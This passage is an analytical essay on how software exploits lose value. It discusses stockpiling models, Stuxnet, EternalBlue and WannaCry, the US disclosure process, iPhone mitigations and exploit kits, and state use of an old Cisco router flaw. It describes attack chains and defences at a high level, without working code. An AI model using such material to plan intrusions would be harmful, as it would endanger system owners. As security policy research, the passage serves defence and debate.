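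These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. Nobody measured stealth, persistence or the stakes beforehand, and an early attack fits the model if stealth was high, persistence was low or the stakes were high. At least one of these will usually seem true in hindsight. Testing the model would require an attacker's own estimates from before the decision, which governments don't publish.

Some of the model's assumptions are also doubtful. It keeps P constant, although RAND's exploits were most likely to die in their first year. With RAND's death rates, the best threshold in the die example is 3 for a new exploit and 4 for one that has survived a year, so it makes sense to be slightly more patient with older exploits.

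The model also assumes that each year's stakes are independent of the previous year's. Axelrod and Iliev accept that this is wrong over very short periods, and a war or crisis can keep stakes high for months. An attacker who loses an exploit on the first day of a war will be without it for the rest of the war. The model leaves out this reason to hold back.

A larger omission is the opponent, since the formula describes only one attacker with one exploit. Axelrod and Iliev say that a fuller treatment would let both sides attack and learn. If two states suspect that they hold exploits for the same flaw, each has to worry that the other will use its exploit first and prompt a patch. That risk lowers P for both and gives each a reason to act first.

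Gains are hard to estimate even for the attacker. Stuxnet escaped from Natanz, and by late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, some 40% of them outside Iran. The escape exposed the operation. This broke a precedent against industrial sabotage by computer and warned owners of power plants and pipelines that such attacks were possible. Axelrod and Iliev say that both effects belonged in the estimate of the gain, but the planners may not have given them proper weight.

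### Why using an exploit need not destroy it

In the formula, an exploit's owner has a reason to wait only if the exploit is less likely to survive use (S) than storage (P). Hall and Rowe argue that the gap between the two is often smaller than the phrase "single-use" suggests, because every step from noticing an attack to installing the last patch can be slow or fail.

Stuxnet shows how badly the patching step can go. In January 2015 the German researcher Michael Heerklotz reported that Microsoft's 2010 fix for the shortcut flaw was incomplete. He told Threatpost that he found a way around it in about ten hours. Microsoft closed the gap that March, and Kaspersky's *Patch Tuesday March 2015* (2015) reports no sign that attackers had used it. They didn't need to, because the original exploit was still in wide use. According to a news report on Packet Storm, *Windows Bug Used To Spread Stuxnet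 Worlds Most Exploited*, about a quarter of the Kaspersky users who encountered any exploit in 2016 encountered one for this flaw, more than for any other. Those figures count attempts, not successful break-ins, but attackers would probably have stopped trying if no unpatched machines were left.

Axelrod and Iliev base their benchmark for stealth on an earlier finding that zero-day attacks last 312 days on average. If the risk of discovery is constant, about 31% of attacks last more than a year. S would then be at least 0.31, because discovery comes before the patch. In the first die example, raising S from 0.2 to 0.31 lowers the best threshold from 4 to 3. Hall and Rowe's point therefore doesn't weaken the case for early use, but it changes the reason from fear of losing the exploit to an expectation of keeping it.

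Hall and Rowe also suggest how a designer might raise S, using a formula from engineers who study whether military aircraft survive their missions. Survivability is one minus the product of susceptibility (here, the chance that defenders detect the weapon) and vulnerability (the chance that they can then stop it). A weapon that defenders detect half the time, and stop in 40% of those cases, survives 80% of the time. Concealment lowers susceptibility, while redundancy lowers vulnerability, as a second engine does for an aircraft. Stuxnet's many ways of spreading are an example of redundancy.

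They caution that reuse has limits. Weapons built for one target tend to have dramatic effects, which attract investigators and publicity. A military that needs a reliable result cannot count on careless victims as criminals can. An attack hidden well enough to repeat may do too little damage to be worth repeating. Hall (2017), in *Time Sensitivity in Cyberweapon Reusability*, similarly distinguishes ransomware, whose makers expect to reuse it, from highly tailored weapons meant to have a major effect once. She adds that victims often share information about an attack with only a few agencies, which may leave other targets exposed to the same exploit.

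Reusability also affects what a rival can learn from a count of exploits. Hall and Rowe observe that a state with highly reusable weapons doesn't, in principle, need a large stockpile. Two states could each declare ten exploits and still differ greatly in what they could do, if one state's exploits could survive many attacks and the other's would be lost after one.

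## EternalBlue, an exploit that was kept, stolen, patched and still used

The US National Security Agency (NSA) used EternalBlue, an exploit against Microsoft Windows, for more than five years. The agency lost control of it because someone stole a copy, not because a victim noticed an attack. In May 2017, about two months after Microsoft released a patch, criminals used the stolen code to infect more than 300,000 computers.

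### From secret tool to public code

Most of what outsiders know about the NSA's use of EternalBlue comes from former employees who spoke to the Washington Post that month. One called the intelligence it produced "unreal", according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, the Daily Herald's reprint of the Post's report. Early versions tended to crash the target's computer, so staff needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target until the agency made the exploit more stable. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about, but the NSA kept it secret.

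In August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers published a first set of hacking tools online, including exploits for equipment made by Cisco and Fortinet. Fortune (2016) reported a month later that investigators doubted both early explanations, that someone like Edward Snowden had leaked the tools or that Russia had broken into NSA headquarters. Former officials told the Washington Post that the tools were identical to ones taken by Harold Martin, a contractor who had allegedly stolen almost all of the agency's hacking tools. It was still unclear how the Shadow Brokers got their copies.

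The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017, at least six months after the first leak. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* points out that the NSA did not warn the public. In April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue itself as working code, not just a description of the flaw, so even a novice could attack with it.

WannaCry followed on 12 May. It encrypted the files on a victim's computer, demanded a ransom, and could spread from one machine to the next without help. It disrupted hospitals in Britain, the Interior Ministry in Russia and tax offices in Brazil. SC Magazine reported more than 300,000 infected computers. American systems mostly escaped, and by then the US military and many other institutions had updated the software most at risk. At the end of June a second attack, NotPetya, spread around the world using EternalBlue and another leaked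 exploit, EternalRomance, according to VICE.

| Date | Event | Who had the code | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| By early 2012 | The NSA is using EternalBlue | The NSA | Vulnerable versions of Windows |
| Unknown, probably by August 2016 | Someone copies the NSA's tools | The NSA and at least one other party | Vulnerable versions of Windows |
| March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch | The NSA and at least one other party | Machines without the patch |
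| April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | Anyone | Machines without the patch |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry begins to spread | Anyone | Machines without the patch |
| End of June 2017 | NotPetya begins to spread | Anyone | Machines without the patch |

### Losing exclusive use and losing effect

After the theft, the NSA no longer had EternalBlue to itself, but its own copy worked as well as before. The exploit stopped working only on machines whose owners installed the patch.

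The holder of an exploit may not learn for months or years that it has been stolen. Until then, in Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the holder will overestimate the exploit's persistence and may wait too long to use it. Once it discovers the theft, it has a reason to use the exploit quickly or report the flaw. After the first Shadow Brokers release, the Obama administration chose to alert the affected companies. A former senior official explained that the tools had by then lost some of their intelligence value.

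Theft also causes losses beyond those that RAND measured. Ablon and Bogart would have recorded EternalBlue as dead in March 2017, after at least five years, which is close to their median lifetime. They would have left it out of their lifetime estimate, as they did the eight exploits that BUSBY disclosed, because the NSA itself reported the flaw. At the RAND rate, a library of 25 exploits loses about three a year, but a thief who copies the whole library can put all 25 at risk on the same day.

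EternalBlue lost its effect much more slowly. WannaCry began between six and ten weeks after the patch, and NotPetya about three months after it, yet both still infected machines. Attackers were still trying one of Stuxnet's exploits six years after Microsoft's first fix, so it isn't unusual for an exploit to stay in use long after a patch.

More recent figures suggest patching is still slow. Federal News Network's *Gold Eagle won't stop breaches on its own* (2026) cites a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that the median time from disclosure to patch is 43 days and rising. An attack timed like WannaCry would therefore still reach many unpatched machines, although Verizon's figure covers flaws in general and one as notorious as EternalBlue's might be patched faster. Google's researchers recorded 141 flaws that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127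 in all of 2025. The researchers think n-days account for most of the growth, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

### How the US government decides which flaws to keep

The US government now uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP, to decide whether to tell companies about flaws like the one EternalBlue exploits. ("Equities" here means the interests each agency has at stake.) According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the government created the process in 2010 but acknowledged it only in 2014, while denying that it had known about Heartbleed.

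Under the 2010 charter, an agency that finds a zero-day describes it to a secretariat and recommends whether to keep or disclose it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. If they can't agree, a review board votes. Its members include the NSA and the CIA, which use such flaws, and the Department of Homeland Security, which has to defend against them.

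If the board votes to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to do so. If the board votes to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year. It must also reconsider within one business day if the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw.

The White House published a revised charter in November 2017, amid growing concern about hoarded exploits and the loss of classified tools (The Washington Times, 2017). The charter gives priority to the public's interest and the security of critical systems, unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. According to the charter, disclosing a flaw should be the right choice in the vast majority of cases.

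That test is hard to apply because the same facts can support either choice. Samir Jain, a former White House cyber official, told the Post that a flaw in widely used software may give access to more targets but could also do broader harm. EternalBlue was an extreme case of both. Katie Moussouris, who used to lead security strategy at Microsoft, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists for weighing the risk. Even Microsoft finds it hard to know how many medical devices and banking machines contain a given piece of its code.

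The NSA's first decision to keep EternalBlue's flaw probably never went through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The agency was using the exploit by early 2012, and Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, says that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed flaws, and it did so internally. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) argued that the agency apparently turned to the VEP only when it could no longer prevent the exploit's release.

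### What 39 disclosures reveal about the stock

For years officials said they disclosed about 90% of the flaws they found or reviewed, but gave no totals. The first public count is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a one-page document that Senator Ron Wyden published in the last weeks of the Biden administration. In fiscal year 2023, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the VEP, of which 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws it had kept in earlier years. The law requires similar figures going back to 2018, but no other year's were public when Zero Day reported on the document.

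The ten older flaws show that the government was keeping at least ten when the year began, but not how many more it had. Its total stock could have been 20 or 200.

The 90% figure doesn't settle how many flaws were still secret at the end of 2023, because the public count fits two readings of it. If the 29 were 90% of the new submissions, the board kept about three new flaws that year, and the older stock could have been any size. If the 39 were 90% of everything the board considered, including the kept flaws it must revisit each year, only about four remained secret.

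Some flaws skip the review because agencies can exempt those they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. Zero Day explains that a seller would insist on a non-disclosure agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers flaws that other buyers are especially likely to have. These are among the most dangerous to the public if left unpatched.

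The document also leaves out what happened after the disclosures. The intelligence agencies don't collect information on how many of the 39 flaws the makers patched, so nobody can tell from the count how many exploits stopped working. The document also doesn't give the board's reasons for changing its mind about the ten older flaws. Zero Day points out that if the board did so because someone else was exploiting them, the number would be useful evidence of how often rivals find the same flaws.

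The classified version of the report has to give Congress's intelligence committees a fuller count, with the number of flaws submitted for review and the number excluded from it. Wyden's office told Zero Day that even this isn't enough for proper oversight, and that the public still doesn't know how often agencies with offensive missions outvote those with defensive ones.

### The dispute over keeping flaws secret

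Critics argue that a government that keeps a flaw secret leaves its own citizens open to attack by anyone else who finds or steals it. Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised the US government for "stockpiling" flaws that it often couldn't keep secure, as Fortune (2017) reported. An article in The Conversation argued that if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, users would have had much more time to update their software.

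Earlier disclosure would probably have helped a lot. Over five years, many owners who never install patches would have replaced their computers with newer ones that already had the fix. An early patch would also have drawn attackers' attention to the flaw, but they would have had to write their own exploit instead of getting the NSA's finished one, as they did in 2017. The NSA would have lost whatever it learned by using EternalBlue during those years, which outsiders can't measure.

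Richard Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director until shortly before WannaCry, said that disclosing every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament". A state that discloses a flaw gives up its own exploit, but it disarms a rival only if the rival relies on the same flaw. Nobody knows how often that happens, as the RAND and Harvard studies of rediscovery showed. When the government published the revised charter, Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, made a related case for using some flaws against "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise escape notice (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017).

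Benincasa regards disclosure as the closest thing to cyber disarmament that states can practise, but accepts that it has limits. Even if every state disclosed every flaw, attackers could still trick people, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with software before it reaches the customer. States usually disclose on their own initiative, not under an agreement. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm about handling vulnerabilities responsibly, but the norm set no deadlines and didn't address flaws that states keep for spying or war.

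A third position is that the NSA was right to keep EternalBlue but failed to guard it. Keith Alexander, who ran the agency until 2014, told the Post that the government had to protect its tools better. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon official, thought the disclosure process had worked, since Microsoft had a patch ready before the attack. He faulted senior officials for not telling the public that installing it was urgent.

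That defence depends partly on luck. The Post also reports the critics' reply that the Shadow Brokers might have published the exploits in 2014, before the US government began upgrading its computers, or when Microsoft had no patch. Better security lowers the chance of a theft but doesn't reduce the damage if one happens. The case for disclosure is therefore strongest for flaws like the one EternalBlue exploited, in software that almost everyone uses, and weaker for flaws in products that few people outside the target country run.

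In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the US government must change how it decides which flaws to keep, because AI will soon uncover many more of them. If AI also makes rediscovery more common, Herr's case for keeping fewer flaws becomes stronger.

### Why a stolen exploit is not like a stolen missile

Smith compared the leaks to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. After NotPetya, the New York Times made a similar comparison, to missiles lost by the Air Force. Thomas Rid, then a professor of security studies at King's College London, told VICE that such comparisons were "intellectually lazy and misleading".

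VICE's main objection to comparing EternalBlue with a stolen missile is that a software company can fix the flaw behind an exploit. For the comparison to hold, the missile's maker would have had to disable the stolen missiles remotely after a warning from the Pentagon. Microsoft's patch did something like this, but only on the machines that received it. VICE adds that people can send each other an exploit as a text file, and that anyone may find the same flaw in software on general sale. It accepts Stuxnet, which was designed to cause physical damage, as a weapon, but distinguishes it from EternalBlue, which attackers could adapt to many purposes.

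Smith's comparison is still fair as a complaint about security, since the NSA failed to protect something dangerous, but it is misleading as a guide to counting. Stealing a missile moves it from the owner's stock to the thief's, so the owner can discover the loss by checking the stock. Copying an exploit adds one to the thief's total but leaves the owner's unchanged. The NSA could truthfully have declared the same number of working exploits the day before the theft and the day after.

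## How Apple's iPhone defences put whole groups of exploits out of use

Microsoft's patch stopped EternalBlue by repairing a single flaw, which Microsoft first had to learn about. A mitigation is a general defence against a whole class of flaws, so it can disable an exploit even when only the exploit's owner has found the flaw. Secrecy and careful use don't protect the owner against this, and one new mitigation can disable several exploits on the same day.

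Apple has built a series of mitigations into the iPhone. Their effect is easier to check than it is on most products, because Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) lists 23 iPhone exploits from a single kit and the software versions each one targets. Most of these exploits stopped working because Apple fixed the specific flaws they used, while the mitigations mainly forced the kit's makers to add more exploits. Apple's newest mitigation, memory tagging, may do more, but it works only on phones sold since September 2025.

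### Sandboxes, signed pointers and Lockdown Mode

According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, the known spyware chains against iPhones, Windows and Android all exploit memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Apple's older defences don't remove these flaws, but they limit what an attacker can do with one.

A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, so that an attacker who takes over one app doesn't get the whole phone. Apple's browser, Safari, has several. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) explains that the part of Safari that displays web pages has the tightest restrictions. The part that draws graphics has more privileges, but still can't reach much of the system. An attacker who comes in through a web page therefore needs at least one more exploit to get out of Safari's sandboxes.

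Apple added pointer authentication to its A12 chip in 2018. A pointer is a number that gives a location in memory, and programs use some pointers to find the instructions they should run next. An attacker who can alter memory can change such a pointer to lead to instructions they have chosen. With pointer authentication, the chip adds a short signature to each protected pointer and checks the signature before the pointer is used, so an altered pointer fails the check. Attackers have found ways around this. Apple acknowledges that timing differences in its first version could reveal a valid signature.

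Lockdown Mode is a setting for people who think spies may target them. It blocks most types of message attachment, limits web features and stops FaceTime calls from strangers, according to The Geek's *Защита Apple не спасла*, a Russian-language news report. An exploit can't use a flaw in a feature that the owner has turned off. The Coruna kit checks for Lockdown Mode and quits if it is on, perhaps because its exploits would fail or because its makers wanted to avoid the people most likely to notice an attack.

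### How memory tagging works

Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. It mainly targets two kinds of programming mistake. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the rest spills into the next block. In a use-after-free, a program keeps using a block after giving it back, when the system may have put something else there.

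The defence builds on a design that the chip company Arm published in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs. It works in five steps:

1. When a program asks for memory, the system picks a secret tag for the block and gives the program a pointer that carries the same tag.
2. Each time the program uses the pointer, the chip compares the two tags and allows access only if they match.
3. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so an overflow runs into memory with the wrong tag and the chip blocks it.
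4. When the system reuses a block, it changes the tag, so an old pointer to that block no longer matches.
5. After a mismatch, the operating system can shut the program down.

With 16 possible tags, a random guess would succeed about one time in 16. A wrong guess usually crashes the program, which ends the attack and may leave evidence, so attackers would much rather learn the tag first. Researchers had already learned tags on Google's Pixel phones by measuring small differences in the chip's timing. Apple says it designed its chips so that tag values cannot affect timing in this way. It also rejected an option in Arm's design that saves time by reporting mismatches late, because an attacker could use the delay.

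The chip can block the use of a flaw that nobody has discovered yet. But tagging doesn't help against mistakes that involve no stray memory access, such as the missing password check in Ledgerbox. It also misses an overflow that stays within a single block, because the whole block has one tag. Apple describes such overflows as extremely rare.

The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?* (2025) notes that GrapheneOS, an operating system popular on Pixel phones, had its own version of tagging as a defence before Apple did. Google had also offered tagging to at-risk users who opted in, but Apple argues that its version is more effective because it designed the chip and the operating system together.

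### Apple's own test, and the exploits that got through

Apple's evidence comes from its own staff, who attacked the design from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype phones. They took exploit chains that attackers had used against earlier iPhones and tried to rebuild them for the new system. Apple's chart of six such chains shows the defence stopping each one. The team could not get any of the chains working again, even by replacing the blocked steps with new flaws. Apple says that when one step failed, most of the other parts were useless too, so an attacker would have to start again with new flaws.

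This is a company's claim about its own product, and Apple chose both the chains and the testers. The test is also better evidence about old exploits than about future ones, since the people who wrote those chains weren't trying to defeat memory tagging. Apple's team also examined some newer flaws that it thought most likely to survive, with the same result. But the result for old exploits is the one that matters to a state with an existing arsenal. If Apple is right, a state that held those six chains in secret could not have used any of them against the iPhone 17 from the day it went on sale.

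About eight months later, in May 2026, the security company Calif announced what it believed was the first public exploit to get past Apple's new protection on a Mac and corrupt the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Its staff found the flaws on 25 April, with help from an AI model, and had a working exploit by 1 May. The exploit starts from an ordinary user account, so an attacker would first need another way into the machine.

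Calif then turned to phones. Calif's *iPhone* (2026) presents videos that the company showed at a security conference in Paris on 16 October, including one of an attack that needs one click in the messaging app Signal. The Geek reports that on 3 November Calif showed a hacked iPhone 18 Pro with Lockdown Mode on. That attack began with a PDF file that the user had to accept. Apple had earlier said that it knew of no successful commercial spyware attack on a phone in Lockdown Mode.

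The videos suggest that a skilled team can beat the newest defences, but not that spies or criminals have done so. They are consistent with Apple's statement, because Calif is a research team, not a spyware vendor, and hasn't published the technical details.

Apple has already released an update that blocks at least part of this work, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*. (A jailbreak removes Apple's restrictions from a phone.) Calif's November video shows a phone that stays hacked after its owner installs iOS 27.2, but The Geek notes that nobody outside the company knows whether a phone already running 27.2 can be hacked. An update may therefore protect phones that have not yet been hacked without removing an attacker from those that have.

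### Coruna as a dated inventory

Google's researchers first captured parts of Coruna in February 2025. They recovered the whole kit at the end of that year, when one of its users mistakenly deployed a version that still contained the developers' names for each exploit. The kit has five complete chains, made from 23 exploits, for iPhones running iOS 13.0 (September 2019) to iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023).

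| What the exploit does | Number in the kit | Versions of iOS that fixed the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over the part of the browser that shows web pages | 5 | 15.2, 15.6, 16.2, 16.6, 17.3 |
| Gets past pointer authentication | 5 | Unknown |
| Escapes from the browser's sandbox | 2 | 16.5, 17.0 |
| Attacks the kernel | 6 | 14.2 (two exploits), 14.7, 16.5.1, 17.0, 17.3 |
| Gets past a further layer that protects memory from a compromised kernel | 5 | 14.5, 16.6, 17.0, 17.4, 17.5 |

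Twelve of the 23 exploits exist only to get past one of Apple's general defences. On a phone without those defences, the makers could have used just the browser and kernel exploits. Such defences can therefore make an arsenal look larger, because the holder needs more exploits to do the same thing.

The total of 23 is also a poor guide to what the kit can do to any one phone. Only five of the exploits cover iOS 17.2.1, which was the latest version until Apple released iOS 17.3 on 22 January 2024. That release fixed the flaws behind the kit's newest browser and kernel exploits. Two of the exploits in the last row of the table still covered iOS 17.3, but they were useless without a way into the phone, so the kit no longer had a complete chain for the latest version. By the release of iOS 17.5 in May 2024, none of the 23 covered the latest version.

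Against phones that had not updated, the kit was as good as ever. Google saw three groups use it in 2025, all of them after Apple had fixed every flaw with a known repair date:

- In February, a customer of a surveillance company used it against selected targets. One phone was running iOS 17.2, and the browser exploit relied on a flaw that Apple had patched 13 months earlier.
- In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group put it on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked selected iPhone users from one area.
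- By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on fake finance websites to steal cryptocurrency from any visitor with a vulnerable iPhone.

An old exploit works only on out-of-date phones, so it is worth more to a criminal, who can attack everyone and profit from the few who haven't updated, than to an intelligence agency that wants one particular person's messages. This may be why Coruna spread from spies to criminals. Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands, but suspects an active market in "second hand" zero-days. The kit's new users also obtained methods for getting past Apple's mitigations, which they can combine with new flaws.

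Coruna also supports an earlier doubt about the RAND lifetimes. Google could not match eleven of its exploits to entries in the main public catalogue of flaws, although Apple had fixed at least six of the flaws they used. Analysts relying on public records could easily have counted some of these exploits as living.

### DarkSword and the move to older phones

The makers of a second kit, DarkSword, avoided a mitigation instead of breaking it. The kit uses six flaws to attack iOS 18.4 to 18.7. One of Apple's defences stops a phone from running program files that lack an approved signature. DarkSword's makers wrote every stage in JavaScript, which Safari runs as part of ordinary web pages, so they needed no equivalent of the five Coruna exploits in the table's last row.

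Apple fixed the first of the six flaws in iOS 18.6 and the last, which let attackers bypass pointer authentication, in iOS 26.3 (Apple skipped the numbers between 18 and 26). From November 2025, surveillance companies and suspected state groups used the kit in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. One of these users was the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna a few months earlier, so it had replaced an ageing set of exploits within about half a year.

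Researchers disclosed DarkSword in March 2026, and a newer version appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week (Help Net Security, *An Instagram ad was all it took*, 2026). One attack began when an Instagram ad loaded as the phone's owner scrolled. The advertising-security company Confiant found a larger campaign, which *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) traces to more than 480 advertising domains between May and November 2026. The campaign targeted people in over 47 countries with exploits from the Coruna and DarkSword families.

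Apple's September 2025 claim that the iPhone had never suffered a successful, widespread malware attack is now hard to maintain. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security company iVerify attributes about 75% of its detections to criminals using the two kits. iVerify found 1.07 infections per 1,000 consumer scans. The rate among all iPhone users may be lower, since people who scan their phones may already suspect a problem, and iVerify sells protection against such attacks.

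So far these criminals have looked for less protected phones instead of trying to defeat the newest defences. UA.News' *Researchers uncover campaign to hack vulnerable iPhones with one tap* says the known kits work only up to iOS 18. Confiant found signs of interest in iOS 26 but no confirmed exploit for it. This is little evidence about memory tagging, because every iPhone that has it came with iOS 26 or later. At least five of DarkSword's six flaws involve memory, so it doesn't show attackers switching to mistakes that tagging cannot catch. Its makers probably wrote it before they had any reason to switch.

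### Fewer flaws to exploit on Android

Google has also tried to prevent memory flaws by writing some of Android in languages such as Rust, which check how a program uses memory and reject most of the mistakes behind overflows and use-after-free flaws. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reports that the number of memory-safety flaws found in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, as more new code used these languages. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that by 2025 such flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities, compared with an industry norm of about 70%.

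Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about five million lines, which Google caught before release. The C and C++ code is also older, so people have had more time to find its flaws. These figures give a ratio of 5,000 to one, but the true ratio could be well below that and still be very large.

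The new language affects holders of exploits most when developers use it to replace old code. Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, has rewritten in Rust the parts that read PNG images, web fonts and a common data format. Any secret exploit against the old versions would fail against the new ones. RAND would have classed this loss as a "code refactor". Like Safari, Chrome has a sandbox that an attacker must escape.

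### Whether hardening shortens an exploit's life

RAND's comparison of exploit lifetimes between platforms predates pointer authentication. The Coruna exploit kit provides newer but narrower evidence. Apple fixed the kit's five browser flaws in December 2021, July 2022, December 2022, July 2023 and January 2024, so its makers needed a new browser exploit about every six months to keep attacking fully updated phones. This interval shows how often they had to replace exploits, but not how long each one lasted, because outsiders don't know how long the makers had held each exploit before they needed it.

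Hardening can shorten the life of an exploit chain even if each exploit lasts as long as before. Suppose exploits expire independently at the RAND rate, with a mean life of 6.9 years. A chain that needs both a browser exploit and a kernel exploit then lasts about 3.5 years on average, because it breaks when either one fails. If two mitigations force the attacker to add two more exploits, the average falls to about 1.7 years. In practice, the attacker can replace a failed exploit unless the new defence also makes the rest of the chain unusable, as Apple claims memory tagging does.

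A mitigation can also shrink an arsenal by making new exploits harder to write. If a defence doubled the work needed for each exploit and the budget stayed the same, the arsenal would gain half as many exploits each year and eventually shrink to half its size. Apple expects memory tagging to raise attackers' costs significantly. Calif's six-day exploit suggests that the increase may not be very large for experts with AI tools, although one success is weak evidence of the usual cost.

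All these effects depend on which phone the target owns. An Apple security guide lists the iPhone's protections by chip generation and shows that memory tagging needs an A19 chip or later. If owners replaced their phones every four years on average, only about a quarter of iPhones would have memory tagging a year after launch. An update can bring some of Apple's software defences to older phones, but it can't add tagging, which has to be built into the chip.

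Older chips can also have flaws that no update will fix. In June 2026 researchers published an exploit for such a flaw in the code that starts the phone, which is built permanently into the chip. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years targets chips* (2026) reports that some of the affected phones still run Apple's latest software. The exploit will work against the affected phones until their owners replace them, which fits Smeets's expectation that hardware flaws last longer than others.

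## A 2018 Cisco flaw that state hackers still used in 2025

A flaw that an update can fix may last as long as one built into a chip if nobody installs the update. In August 2025 the FBI and Cisco reported that Russian state hackers were breaking into network equipment through a flaw that Cisco had patched in 2018. A week later, American and allied agencies listed the same flaw among those that Chinese hackers had used against telecoms companies.

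### The Russian and Chinese campaigns

The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2018-0171, is in Smart Install, a Cisco feature for setting up new network equipment remotely. It lets an outsider without a password restart a device or run commands on it. A Russian group that Cisco Talos, the company's security research team, calls Static Tundra has used the flaw since at least 2021, about three years after the patch. Talos links the group to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service.

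The group's victims include telecoms companies, universities and manufacturers in North America, Asia, Africa and Europe. Most are in Ukraine and allied countries, and attacks on Ukrainian organisations increased when the war began. Cisco's researchers think the group works through a prepared list of internet addresses, probably taken from public scans, and copies each device's configuration file, which holds its settings. They believe it collects these files in bulk and uses them later, as Russia's priorities change.

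A configuration file can contain passwords, and a stolen password may work for years because networks change slowly. Installing the patch doesn't change the password, so the exploit may need to work only once on each device. A count of exploits wouldn't include the access the group keeps afterwards.

The FBI warned on 20 August, the same day as Cisco, that over the past year the group had collected configuration files from thousands of devices linked to American critical infrastructure. On some devices, it changed the settings to give itself access, then explored the victims' networks and showed interest in the protocols that industrial control systems use. The group also got in through SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment remotely, so the 2018 flaw doesn't account for all of this activity.

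NSA's *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026), a joint advisory from July, gives the flaw a smaller role. Center 16 mainly scans for devices that accept common or default SNMP passwords, and exploits known flaws only "occasionally". The advisory names one other flaw, from 2008, which affects only equipment that Cisco no longer supports. The group has its own tools for hiding inside a router, but it uses publicly available exploit code, and its methods of getting in were open to anyone.

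The Chinese campaign was larger. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, announced an advisory about it on 27 August, based on investigations in several countries. Agencies from 13 countries co-signed the advisory, NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025). It describes hackers who have broken into telecoms, government, transport, hotel and military networks since at least 2021, and who partly overlap with the group known as Salt Typhoon. The stolen data can help China's intelligence services track people's communications and movements around the world.

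The agencies found that these hackers were having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws. The agencies had not seen them use any zero-days. Of the five flaws the agencies told defenders to fix first, two date from 2024, two from 2023 and one, the Smart Install flaw, from 2018.

The agencies saw no zero-days, but they may have missed some. They describe how the hackers first get in as "a critical information gap", and investigators are more likely to miss a zero-day than a method they already know. Even so, the campaign supports Smeets's view that exploits, and zero-days in particular, are a small part of what makes a cyber force effective. If China had declared every zero-day it held in 2025, the list might have included nothing that these hackers are known to have used.

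### Why the patch never reached the equipment

Some devices can't be patched at all. Cisco Talos says Static Tundra's targets are often past their "end of life", the date after which the maker stops supporting a product. RAND called exploits against such products immortal. Equipment other than routers has the same problem. According to the Hindustan Times, cyberattacks disabled refrigeration systems in French supermarkets in October 2026, and the systems' maker, Danfoss, said most were older models that no longer received patches.

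Missing support can't fully explain why the Cisco flaw stayed open, because owners can also close it by switching off Smart Install. Many evidently neither patched their devices nor switched the feature off. Some may not have known that they had the device. Organisations buy equipment over decades, and they merge, move offices and lose the staff who installed it. The 2026 advisory recommends services that scan the internet for an organisation's own exposed systems, which would be of little use if every organisation kept an accurate list of its equipment.

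Other owners know about the device but are reluctant to update it. Updating a router usually means restarting it, which cuts off everyone who depends on it, and an update that goes wrong can keep them cut off for hours. A telecoms company or hospital therefore has to schedule the work and prepare a way to undo the update. Postponing it can look sensible each time, because the outage is certain while an attack may never happen.

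When nobody manages a device, nobody decides whether to update it. A hacked router may also keep carrying traffic normally, so its owner has no reason to check it. According to the 2025 advisory, the Chinese hackers break into devices whose owners don't interest them and use these devices to reach other networks. The harm from leaving a router unpatched may therefore fall mainly on people other than its owner.

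Verizon's median time from disclosure to patch was 43 days, but that figure doesn't show how long the slowest owners take, and Static Tundra looks for those owners. In May 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, asked organisations to fix flaws under active attack on internet-facing systems within 12 hours "where feasible", but the only complete fix for a router that stopped receiving updates years ago is to replace it.

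### How a patch shows attackers where the flaw is

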